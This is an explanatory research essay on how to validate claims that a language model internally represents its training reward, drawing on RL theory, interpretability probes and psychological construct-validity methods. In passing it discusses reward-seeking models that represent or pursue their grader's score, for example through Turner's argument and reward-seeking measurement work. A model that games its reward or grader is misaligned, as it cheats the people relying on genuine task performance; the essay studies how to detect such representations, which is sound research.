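# Construct Validity Standards for Claims That a Model Internally Represents Its Training Reward

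## What it would mean for a model to represent its training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and changing the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, to make models more helpful and better at mathematics and programming. The training reward is the score that the training process gives to an output and uses to update the model. In trained networks, researchers have reported single neurons, directions and learned features that seem to encode this reward.

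Such findings are easy to over-interpret because reward usually correlates with other things. Correct answers and answers to easy questions tend to score well, and high-scoring replies may also have a cheerful tone. A neuron that responds to correctness, easiness or cheerfulness will therefore look like a reward neuron. Psychologists face the same problem with intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly, and they use the term construct validity for whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Before asking that question about reward, we need to define "the model represents its reward", which people use to mean several different things.

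### How reward reaches the weights

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Drawing one token after another from these probabilities produces a completion. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy and written π_θ, where θ stands for the weights.

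In one step of training the model writes a completion to a prompt, and a grader returns a number. The grader may be a test suite, a fixed rule, or a reward model, meaning a second network that has learned to predict human preferences. Training code then adjusts the weights, usually by a policy-gradient method. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) boils these methods down to one expression:

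Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

Here s is the text so far and a is the token the model produced next. The gradient on the right is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. Ψ is a single number that depends on the reward. A positive Ψ makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative Ψ makes it less likely.

Ψ is usually the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline, and rarely the raw reward. Suppose a model writes four answers to one mathematics problem and a checking script scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out subtracts the average score of the other three answers from each answer's score, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1 and each wrong answer gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. If all four answers had scored the same, whether 1 or 0, every advantage would have been 0. The update depends on whether an answer did better or worse than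 average, and *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) summarises policy gradients in general the same way.

The network never receives the reward during this procedure. The completion is finished before the grader runs. When the training code passes the text through the network again to compute the gradient, the input is still only the text, and the reward enters afterwards as a multiplier. Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* compares the process to telling a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. Eventually the breeder has dogs that sit on command, though none ever received a biscuit. The comparison is loose, since a gradient adjusts one network rather than selecting among many, but it correctly shows that reward shapes the model from outside.

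Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work on learning from human feedback, also trains a critic to predict the reward still to come. Lambert describes the critic as a separate network, but according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) it is often a "value head", a small output layer attached to the language model. If the value head shares the model's layers and its prediction errors are used to update them, training directly pushes those layers towards encoding expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is popular for training models to reason, has no critic and compares completions with one another. A reward-like neuron would therefore be much less surprising in a model trained using PPO with a shared value head than in one trained using GRPO.

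Reward can also reach a model as text. A developer may include the score in the prompt, or an agent may run the tests and read the result. Pretraining data also contain plenty of writing about reinforcement learning. So a network could hold information about rewards and graders that came entirely from text, not from the multiplier in the equation above.

### What the phrase could mean

A model might be trained to solve mathematics problems, with a script that compares the boxed number at the end of each solution with an answer key. The script gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

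Researchers might find a reward prediction, which is an internal estimate of the score this script would give an output. They might instead find value, which is the reward expected from the present point onward, given how the model usually continues. If a half-written solution contains a slip, and the model catches such slips 30% of the time and otherwise fails, the value at that point is 0.3. If more training raises the rate to 60%, the value becomes 0.6, although neither the text nor the script has changed. Lambert makes a similar distinction between value functions, whose targets change as the policy changes, and outcome reward models, which are networks that learn from fixed labels whether an answer will turn out correct. Experimenters can test for this difference, although Lambert also notes that the two become similar when later rewards count as much as earlier ones, which is the usual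 setting for language models.

A grader representation carries information about being graded or about the grader's criteria, for instance that a script will check only the box. It could be equally active for right and wrong answers, in which case it would not correlate with the score within the task but could still affect behaviour considerably. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) requires this kind of representation before counting a model as reward-seeking.

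Another possibility is a general sense that things are going well, which responds to any kind of success. It might rise when a proof works out, and just as much when a user writes a thank-you that no grader will score.

The last of these is the correlated feature, a property that happened to accompany reward in training. In the standard example, a game-playing agent earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. Ringer explains that the reward selected for both "move towards the coin" and "always move to the right", and the agent could end up with the second. Højmark and colleagues give a medical example, a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

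The table shows what an ideal detector for each property would output on four finished solutions to the boxed-number task. Value and reward prediction share a column because they are equal on a finished solution.

| Finished solution | Reward prediction or value | Correctness | Being graded | Positive tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right number, boxed, during training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right number, no box, during training | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
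| Wrong number that matches a misprint in the answer key, boxed, during training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right number, boxed, in a friendly chat with no grader | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An experiment that contains only solutions like the one in the first row, plus ordinary wrong answers, cannot separate reward prediction from correctness. Adding solutions like those in the second and third rows makes it possible to separate them.

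The third row also shows why it matters to specify "training reward" rather than just "reward". *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes the ground-truth reward, which would capture exactly what the developers want, from the proxy reward that they use. The training reward is always the proxy. A model that accurately represents whether an answer is right, or what people like, encodes something close to the ground truth. That may well be more useful to encode, but reporting it as a representation of the training reward would be a mistake.

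### Reward recovered from behaviour alone

There is one sense in which a trained model contains its reward almost by definition, and it requires no particular internal state. In much of this training the objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting point. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

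maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL( π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the completion, r the reward, π_ref a frozen copy of the starting model, and β the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, both parts fit into one sum over completions:

Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Now define a new distribution by taking the starting model and boosting each completion according to its reward:

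π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all completions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r and putting the result into the sum leaves

β log Z(x) − β · KL( π(y|x) ‖ π*(y|x) )

The policy has no influence on the first term. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is π* itself. Taking logarithms of its definition then gives, at the optimum,

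r(x,y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The reward of a completion is the last term plus the implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training multiplied the completion's probability.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, which the starting model gives equally often. A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0, and β is 0.5. The formula for π* raises the probability of A to about 0.881 and lowers that of B to 0.119. Someone who saw only these probabilities could compute 0.5 · log(0.881/0.5) ≈ 0.283 for A and 0.5 · log(0.119/0.5) ≈ −0.717 for B. These values differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do, but each is lower than the actual reward by β log Z(x), which is about 0.717.

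If the rewards had been 11 and 10, the trained policy and the two implicit rewards would have been the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that reward functions lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt. Behaviour therefore shows which of two answers to one question scored higher, and by how much, but not whether one question was more rewarding than another. Anyone who reads reward from activations across many questions may partly be picking up how hard each question is, and the implicit reward doesn't measure that.

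The calculation uses only two lists of output probabilities. A lookup table with the same probabilities would have the same implicit reward, even with no internal variable representing it. When Rafailov and colleagues write that "the policy network represents both the language model and the (implicit) reward", they mean that one can compute the reward from the network's outputs, which is a weaker claim than an interpretability researcher makes about a reward neuron. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) stress in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that every language model defines an implicit reward relative to some reference, so a model fine-tuned on ordinary text has one too.

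Razin and colleagues also compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute a score from the network's last hidden activations using a trained linear layer. They trained both kinds on the same preference data, starting from six language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The implicit models did worse when the test responses were paraphrases or translations, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The paper's theoretical analysis explains the weakness by showing that raising the implicit reward of one response can leave the reward of a differently worded response with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. This would be surprising if the implicit reward were computed from a general internal representation of quality. In another experiment, the task was to judge whether a route through a network of points visits each point once and returns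 to the start. The implicit reward ranked valid routes above invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new cases, although the underlying models did not generate a single valid route. So the reward can be encoded in ratios between probabilities that are all too small for it to be noticed in ordinary outputs.

The formula holds exactly only at the optimum, which real training runs do not reach. It also requires the KL penalty, which Lambert reports is switched off in many recent recipes for training reasoning models. One can still calculate the log-ratio for a model trained without the penalty, but it is not guaranteed to equal the reward the model was trained on.

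### Turner's argument

Even if behaviour can carry the reward without an internal stand-in, we might still expect reinforcement learning to create one, since it trains on reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against a closely related idea, that a trained agent will come to want reward. The essay calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward.

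The case rests mainly on how training updates a network. When an agent learns to put litter in a bin, it receives its reward while its network is processing litter and bins, and the update strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Computations about reward are strengthened in the same way only if they already exist and contribute to that action. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the everyday word implies something pleasant that the agent would naturally want.

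Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that aim at high reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for reaching red objects. Turner's other example is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it.

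Turner's claim is about what agents pursue, which is separate from what they represent. Under the essay's definition, an agent could be a reward optimizer without explicitly representing reward. A network might also encode its likely score accurately and not use it. But the essay's reasoning about selection applies to representation with little change. If correctness and reward coincide throughout training, the updates don't favor encoding one over the other. Højmark and colleagues cite the essay for the point that a model can consistently earn high reward with no internal concept of reward.

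Turner later added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient training without a learned model of the environment. Methods that explicitly store and propagate estimates of future reward behave differently. The claim of equal selection is also strict only when the correlation is perfect. If the training data contain cases where the red object and the reward do not coincide, updates on those cases favour whatever follows the reward. Turner concedes that a very broad mix of tasks might reinforce reward-related thinking across many contexts at once. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses a similar idea, that a single goal which applies in every context gets reinforced more often than narrow ones. The largest gap for this report is pretraining, whose effect Turner admits to not having analysed. A language model begins reinforcement learning with some concept of reward from its pretraining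 text, so it may already have the computation that an agent starting from nothing would lack, and training could strengthen it.

The burden of proof still seems to fall on whoever claims that a network represents its reward. They can't infer this from the fact that the network was trained with reward, so they have to examine the network itself.

### Looking inside

Most of the evidence comes from a few tools. One is the probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. To build one for reward, researchers run many outputs through the model, record the activations at some layer, and fit a rule, usually linear, that predicts each output's score. A linear rule defines a direction in activation space.

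A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then name these directions, or features, by looking at the text that activates them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the method assumes that the network's concepts are linear and that only a few are active at a time.

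With probes and autoencoders, the experimenter only observes the model's activations. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, and ablation removes one, so the experimenter can see how the output changes.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means a part of the network and sometimes a property of the input. They borrow a distinction from philosophy between a representation's vehicle, the internal state, and its content, what that state is about. Even a clean result from a reward probe identifies only a candidate vehicle. It doesn't establish whether the content is reward, correctness, or something with no convenient name.

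Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers three criteria for deciding whether a model represents a property. They come from the philosophy of cognitive science, and Harding restates them so that experimenters can apply them. The first is that the activations must carry information about the property, which is shown if a probe can predict the property from them on unseen examples.

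The second is use, meaning that the system must rely on that information to do its task. To test this, researchers erase the information about the property and leave all other information intact. The output should then get worse in the way that losing that information would predict. If a model uses information about whether a subject is singular or plural, erasing it should leave the model undecided between "is" and "are". A switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence of use, because it changes the tense and not the number.

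The third is misrepresentation, meaning that the state can be wrong. Harding imagines that BERT, an earlier language model, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone attributes the error to an internal state that marks "waltzes" as a verb. If they are right, changing that state to mark "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

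*Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the third criterion, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out conditions for attributing beliefs to models, treats the criterion as redundant. For reward, it seems worth keeping because different candidate representations fail on different outputs. A genuine reward prediction will sometimes be wrong, and the model should then act as though it will receive the score it wrongly predicted. A correctness detector, if used as a measure of reward, is wrong on exactly those outputs where the grader departs from the truth.

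Harding's use criterion is harder to apply to reward than to grammar. Harding judges whether an output has got worse by the task's own measure of success, and in reinforcement learning the obvious measure is the reward. Ablating a correctness detector will lower the reward, but ablating whatever keeps the sentences fluent will probably lower it too. A drop in reward after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the ablated direction represented reward, and the claim depends almost entirely on the requirement that the ablation leave other information intact. Harding accepts that this is demanding, since one pattern of activations can carry several properties at once, and proposes training further probes to check that the other properties are unchanged. That check is weak when two properties almost always agree, because few examples distinguish them.

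### When a feature agrees with reward 95% of the time

The difficulty is easiest to see with numbers. Take a test set of 2,000 outputs, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and let correctness and reward agree on 95% of them. That makes 1,900 agreements and 100 disagreements. A network that encodes correctness perfectly, and has nothing inside it about reward, will supply a "reward probe" with an accuracy of 95%. Here is how it compares with two other probes:

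| What the probe reads | Right on the 1,900 agreements | Right on the 100 disagreements | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, without error | 1,900 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Reward, with 5% random error | 1,805 | 95 | 95.0% |
| Correctness, but reward in half the disagreements | 1,900 | 50 | 97.5% |

The first two have the same overall accuracy but opposite interpretations. From the first to the third, accuracy rises from 0% to 50% on the only outputs that bear on the question, but only slightly over the whole set. This is because overall accuracy mostly reflects outputs on which the two hypotheses agree.

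Collecting more ordinary data is slow, because reward and correctness disagree on only one new output in twenty. A test set of 200 would contain 10 disagreements, and a probe that guessed at random on those would still get 7 or more right about 17% of the time. With 100 disagreements, the chance of guessing 70 or more correctly is around 4 in 100,000. Seeking out or constructing disagreements is far more efficient. If the probe's training data also contain few disagreements, the probe can fit most of the data by tracking correctness alone.

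The disagreements also need to be varied. Suppose all 100 are correct solutions with no box around the answer. A probe could then reach 100% accuracy by reading from the activations whether the answer is right and whether it is boxed. The model would encode these two ordinary properties separately, and only the probe would combine them into a reward.

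## How psychologists test whether a measure captures what it claims to

A college can check whether its entrance exam works by waiting a year and correlating exam scores with students' grades. The grades are the criterion, the outcome the exam should predict. Nobody has a comparable outcome to check a test of anxiety or intelligence against. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term construct validity while deciding what evidence publishers should provide for tests of such attributes. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the reasoning in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

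### Measuring something that has no criterion

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and expect to show up in test performance. Construct validity matters whenever no available criterion fully defines the attribute. A researcher could measure an animal's hunger as the hours since its last meal, but if hunger means a need for food, this ignores how much energy the animal has used. Expert judgement can be just as flawed a criterion. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. Counting the dots in a test figure may be no worse as evidence of rigidity.

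Training code can log every reward, but the log doesn't show what the network represents. Cronbach and Meehl's main example shows why a claim about representation needs more evidence than a claim about prediction. Suppose scores on a test, X, correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation is enough to say that X predicts sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more support, because X might measure academic ambition instead. Similarly, a probe that predicts the reward with 95% accuracy doesn't establish that the direction it uses represents the reward, because that direction might represent something else that correlates with the reward.

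Cronbach and Meehl then imagine further results. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Average scores are highest in patients with anxiety, followed by depressed patients, people with no diagnosis, and people with psychopathic personalities. X has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The other results alone would barely change how plausible the ambition hypothesis is.

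The predictions come from what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, the interlocking set of laws that involve a construct. Some laws connect constructs with each other, and others connect them with things people can observe, such as sweating palms. At least some must involve observations, or nobody could test the network. On this view, defining anxiety means stating the laws that involve it, so an incomplete network leaves the construct partly undefined.

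The distinctions in the previous section provide the first parts of a network for reward prediction. A reward prediction should follow the answer key even where the key has a misprint. Unlike value partway through a solution, it should not rise merely because the model gets better at catching mistakes.

A measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion first used to justify it. People originally judged temperature by touch, and they adopted the mercury thermometer because its readings roughly matched what they felt. They came to trust it more than touch because different observers got the same readings, melting points measured with it hardly varied, and a theory of moving molecules could explain why it worked. Similarly, psychologists first trusted intelligence tests because the results agreed with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 but three teachers were unimpressed,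 a psychologist would ask what had distorted the teachers' judgement. A reward probe can't correct the log of training rewards, because the log defines what the reward was, but it could still become the best guide to what the model predicted.

Cronbach and Meehl list several other kinds of evidence. One is the known-groups test, which checks whether a measure separates cases whose status the researcher already knows. Thurstone and Chave showed that churchgoers and non-churchgoers scored differently on a scale of attitudes to the church. The match between attendance and scores should be loose, because some people attend without enthusiasm. An intelligence item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, since it would mostly measure age. Researchers can also watch how people arrive at their answers. One researcher did this and found that a US Navy aptitude test depended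 on two abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

Correlations sometimes limit how much of a score the construct can explain. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on laboratory puzzles that require some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the creative part is 0.60² = 36%. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variance. Similar reasoning applies to the earlier example in which correctness and reward agreed on 95% of outputs. If half the outputs are correct and half earn the reward, the two correlate 0.90 and share 81% of their variance, which leaves only 19% that could help to tell them apart.

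### Three ways to read a failed prediction

When a prediction from the network fails, Cronbach and Meehl see three possible explanations. The test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have tested the prediction poorly. Their example is a then-orthodox theory of paranoia, which implied that paranoid patients would show certain signs in their responses to inkblots. If the signs are no more common in these patients than in others, the result alone doesn't show whether the signs or the theory is at fault.

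Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that they think encodes predicted reward. They state in the prompt that the grader now rewards wrong answers, and the activation along that direction doesn't change. The direction may encode correctness instead. It may also encode predicted reward, but training may have fixed the prediction so firmly that a statement in the prompt can't alter it, in which case the researchers were wrong to expect a change. Or the model may not have treated the statement as true.

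Whether to blame the test or the theory for a failed prediction depends on how much independent support each already has. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to revise either one if they then collect fresh data, since a revised theory will naturally fit the results it was adjusted to fit. They warn test developers against always blaming the theory. The same warning seems to apply to interpretability, where a researcher can keep a claim from ever being refuted by renaming the direction after every experiment, for example from "reward" to "reward as the model understood it during training".

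Successful predictions are stronger evidence for a measure's validity when they differ from one another. One scale in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire, was built to identify hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found raised scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and high-school students whose classmates thought them irresponsible. Clinicians who knew the scale would have predicted all of these results. It is hard to think of another explanation that fits all three groups, although it is also hard to say in a sentence what the scale measures.

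### Separating the trait from the method

Four years later, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned part of this advice into a procedure. Campbell and Fiske observe that every test combines a trait with a method. A teacher's rating of a pupil's honesty reflects the pupil's honesty, but also how the teacher uses rating scales and whether the teacher likes the pupil. Two ratings by the same teacher can therefore correlate for reasons unrelated to the traits being rated, an effect called method variance. An early sign of it was a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices.

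To detect method variance, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate everything with everything. One of Campbell and Fiske's examples concerns knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, each tested with verbal and with pictorial questions:

| | Mechanical, verbal | Electrical, verbal | Mechanical, pictorial | Electrical, pictorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
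| Mechanical, verbal | (0.89) | | | |
| Electrical, verbal | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
| Mechanical, pictorial | 0.61 | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
| Electrical, pictorial | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 | (0.67) |

The table has four kinds of entry:

- The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well each test agrees with itself, for instance when the same people take it twice.
- 0.61 and 0.51 are correlations between tests of the same trait by different methods. Campbell and Fiske call these the validity values.
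- 0.63 and 0.64 are correlations between different traits tested by the same method.
- 0.49 and 0.45 are correlations between tests that differ in both trait and method.

Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading such a table. First, the validity values should be clearly above zero and large enough to be interesting, which is evidence of convergent validity. The other three criteria concern discriminant validity. Each validity value should exceed the correlations in its row and column between tests that share neither trait nor method. Preferably, it should also exceed the correlations between different traits tested by the same method. Finally, the traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods are used. For example, if trait A correlates more strongly with B than with C in one part of the table, it should do so in the other parts too.

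The mechanical and electrical tests meet the first criterion easily. They also meet the second, but only narrowly for electrical knowledge (0.51 against 0.49). They fail the third because scores on verbal questions about machines correlate slightly more strongly with scores on verbal questions about electricity than with scores on pictorial questions about machines. The fourth can't be checked because two traits are too few to form a pattern. A researcher who had run only the two mechanical tests would have reported a correlation of 0.61 and probably considered it satisfactory.

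Many of the other matrices in the paper are worse. In one study, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but the ratings correlated with a word-association test of the same traits at only 0.13 for courtesy and 0.12 for honesty. In a study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when the experimenter measured both by running in an activity wheel. This was about as high as each measure's correlation with itself on a retest, which suggests that the wheel mostly measured a rat's general tendency to run in wheels.

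A measure can also fail because it correlates too strongly with measures of something else. A test of social intelligence from the 1930s included subtests on memory for faces, sense of humour and recognising people's moods. On average, these correlated 0.28 with each other but 0.33 with subtests of mental alertness that used a different kind of task. So there was little reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

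The methods in a matrix need to be very different from each other. Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of a scale. Reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity is agreement between very different ones. Two linear probes trained on the same labels at neighbouring layers of a network would be close to the reliability end, so their agreement would be weak evidence of what either one measures.

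Discrimination is harder to establish than convergence. Two clearly distinct methods that agree are enough for a minimal case of convergence, but no study can show that a trait differs from every other trait. It can show only that its measure of one trait overlaps little with its measures of certain others. Campbell and Fiske suggest including both traits that should be unrelated to the one of interest and traits that are similar to it. Social poise, for example, is easy to distinguish from a taste for art but harder to distinguish from leadership. For a reward probe, the obvious similar property to include is correctness.

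### Putting numbers on the overlap

Campbell and Fiske preferred inspecting the table to computing a summary from it. Later researchers wanted a method that relied less on visual judgment, partly because noise makes the raw numbers misleading.

Unreliable measures correlate less than the attributes behind them do. Suppose that each score is a true value plus a random error, and that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values. The errors then add to the spread of the scores without adding anything to their agreement. The correlation between the true values is

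r_true = r_observed / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Measurement error lowers the correlation between two measures, and psychologists adjust for this with the correction for attenuation. If two measures correlate 0.60 and each has a reliability of 0.70, the corrected correlation is 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86. Someone who saw only the uncorrected 0.60 might conclude that the measures capture fairly different things. This mistake is a danger when comparing noisy probes for reward and correctness, because the noisier the probes are, the more distinct they will look.

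Applying the correction to the mechanical and electrical tests shows that noise isn't why they failed the third criterion. The same-trait correlations rise to 0.71 and 0.74, but the same-method correlations rise further, to 0.79 and 0.86. The correction can also overshoot, because the formula assumes that errors are uncorrelated, and Campbell and Fiske point out that errors within one method tend to be correlated. They also warn that a sample with little variation in one trait will depress the correlations involving it. This happens even when the measures are reliable. For example, in a test set where the model gets nearly everything right, correctness will correlate weakly with almost anything.

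A confirmatory factor model makes the split between trait and method explicit. Each standardised score x is a weighted sum of a trait T, a method M and an error e:

x = λT + γM + e

The researcher specifies in advance which test reflects which trait and method, and software estimates the weights that best reproduce the correlations. In the simplest version, every test has the same weights, the methods are unrelated to the traits and to each other, and the two traits correlate by some amount φ. The model then implies that

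- tests of the same trait by different methods correlate λ²
- tests that differ in both correlate λ²φ
- tests of different traits by the same method correlate λ²φ + γ²

In the mechanical and electrical example, these correlations average 0.56, 0.47 and 0.635. So λ² is 0.56, φ is 0.47 / 0.56 ≈ 0.84, and γ² is 0.635 − 0.47 = 0.165. By these estimates, mechanical and electrical knowledge are closely related but distinct.

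That answer depends on the assumption that the two methods are unrelated. Both sets of questions were multiple choice, and some people are more practised or careful at such tests. If λ² is 0.36, γ² is 0.365, the methods correlate about 0.55 and φ is 0.75, the model implies the same three averages. Researchers can't tell from four tests which version is right. Campbell and Fiske raise the same problem with these data when they say that what all four tests share could be practical knowledge or skill at taking tests. They recommend adding methods that differ more. Three traits and three methods give 36 correlations, which are usually enough to estimate separate weights and to let the methods correlate. Researchers can then fit the model with φ fixed at 1 and again with φ free. If the first version fits about as well, they have no evidence of two distinct traits.

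The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, estimates φ without fitting a model. For constructs A and B, each with several indicators (such as questionnaire items), it is

HTMT = mean correlation between A's and B's indicators / √(mean correlation among A's × mean correlation among B's)

A value near 1 means that indicators of different constructs agree about as well as indicators of the same one. By convention, researchers usually take a value above 0.85 as a sign that the constructs are not distinct, or above 0.90 if they expect the constructs to be closely related.

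In the example, the denominator is √(0.61 × 0.51) ≈ 0.56. If the numerator includes only pairs that differ in method, the ratio is 0.47 / 0.56, or about 0.84, which just passes the stricter threshold. But researchers often apply the ratio to items without recording which ones share a method. All four correlations between mechanical and electrical tests then go into the numerator, and the ratio becomes 0.99, which fails both thresholds.

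The ratio also assumes that every indicator reflects its construct equally strongly. Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021), in *HTMT2*, consider this unlikely in most empirical studies and propose a modified version that drops the assumption. None of these calculations can rule out a rival construct that the researcher didn't measure. For example, even if the ratio between reward and correctness is low, the reward measure might still be capturing question difficulty.

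### Is validity about relations or causes?

These methods all work with correlations, and some psychologists think this misses what validity is. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On their account, researchers should study how the attribute produces the score, and spend less effort on how the attribute relates to other attributes.

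Measurement should be defined causally because a device's readings can correlate strongly with a quantity that the device doesn't measure. For example, a device that records the brightness of lightning flashes will give readings that correlate strongly with the loudness of the thunder, because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge. But the device doesn't measure loudness, because loudness has no effect on its readings. Similarly, a correctness detector doesn't measure reward, however closely the two agree in training, because it would give the same reading if the grader had scored the answer differently.

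The causal account also fits how factor models describe data. In an earlier paper, *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that such models make sense only if the unobserved variable is real. They add that a model fitted to differences between people doesn't describe what happens inside any one of them. Intelligence might explain why one person outscores another without being a process in either person's head. Similarly, a factor that accounts for differences between networks, or between thousands of outputs, need not be a variable that one network computes while it writes an answer.

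Much of the work applying these ideas to AI concerns benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring problems in how benchmark designers define what they are measuring, choose tasks and score answers, and made eight recommendations. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks. Even in psychology, Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to measure validity using nomological networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

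Freiesleben (2026) defends Cronbach and Meehl's approach in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. The paper compares it with the causal account and with Messick and Kane's account, on which validity concerns whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the scores. Freiesleben thinks that Messick and Kane's account does too little to explain what a capability such as reasoning is, and that the causal account demands too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways.

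Freiesleben recommends first specifying the network, using theories of human cognition to identify which tasks make up reasoning and how reasoning should relate to working memory or emotional intelligence. Researchers then build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into scores for whole capabilities, and check whether those scores correlate as expected across many models. When the correlations don't match, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since their design is less mature than the psychological theory.

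Borsboom and colleagues object that psychological networks are too loose to identify any one attribute, because many would fit the same few correlations. Freiesleben replies that this limitation is practical, since psychologists can't give one person hundreds of tests, whereas running more benchmarks on a language model is easy. More benchmarks help with chance gaps in the data, but not much when two attributes nearly always coincide, as reward and correctness do on ordinary mathematics problems.

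Freiesleben also considers whether interpretability could rescue the causal account by finding capabilities inside the network, but objects that the results so far are fragmentary and concern narrow things, such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. This objection is reasonable for reasoning or morality but much weaker for reward prediction. Reward is a single number with a known correct value for every output, so predicting it resembles the narrow cases more than the broad ones. A claim that a model internally represents its reward is also a claim about what exists inside the model, which correlations between behavioural scores can't establish, so the causal account requires the right kind of evidence for it. The correlations are still useful as a first test because, as Freiesleben notes, a real causal structure should produce them.

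### Changing the internal state directly

The causal account is hard to apply to people because psychologists can sometimes shift an attribute but can rarely set it to a chosen value. Cronbach and Meehl suggest making people feel personally involved in a task to see whether a supposed measure of involvement rises. They also describe patients who did worse on a maze test after brain operations, but not on verbal tests. The maze test's inventor took this as evidence that it measured planning. But surgery changes many things at once, and nobody can reverse it to retest the patient.

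Experimenters can change a few of a network's activations and rerun it on the same text with nothing else altered. The network has no memory of the first run unless someone puts it in the prompt. Experimenters can also copy activations from one run into another, a technique called activation patching, and trace an effect through the network layer by layer. These methods come close to the study of processes that Borsboom and colleagues ask for.

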